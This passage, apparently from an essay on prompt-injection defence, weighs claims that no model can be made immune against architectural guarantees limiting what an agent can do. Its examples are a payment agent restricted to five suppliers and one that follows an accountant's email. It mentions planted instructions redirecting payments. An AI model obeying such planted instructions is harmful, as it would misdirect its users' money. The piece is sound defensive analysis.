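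The two positions are therefore more compatible than they sound. OpenAI and the NCSC are right that nobody knows how to make a model immune, and a test in which no attack succeeded in ten attempts per scenario doesn't refute them. Architectural guarantees can still make particular kinds of harm impossible, even if the model isn't immune. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work an agent can do within such guarantees. They work well for an agent that pays five known suppliers, since a planted instruction to pay somebody else would fail however the model reacted. They are poorly suited to an agent told to follow an accountant's email, because no plan written in advance can distinguish the accountant's wishes from those of somebody who has broken into the mailbox.
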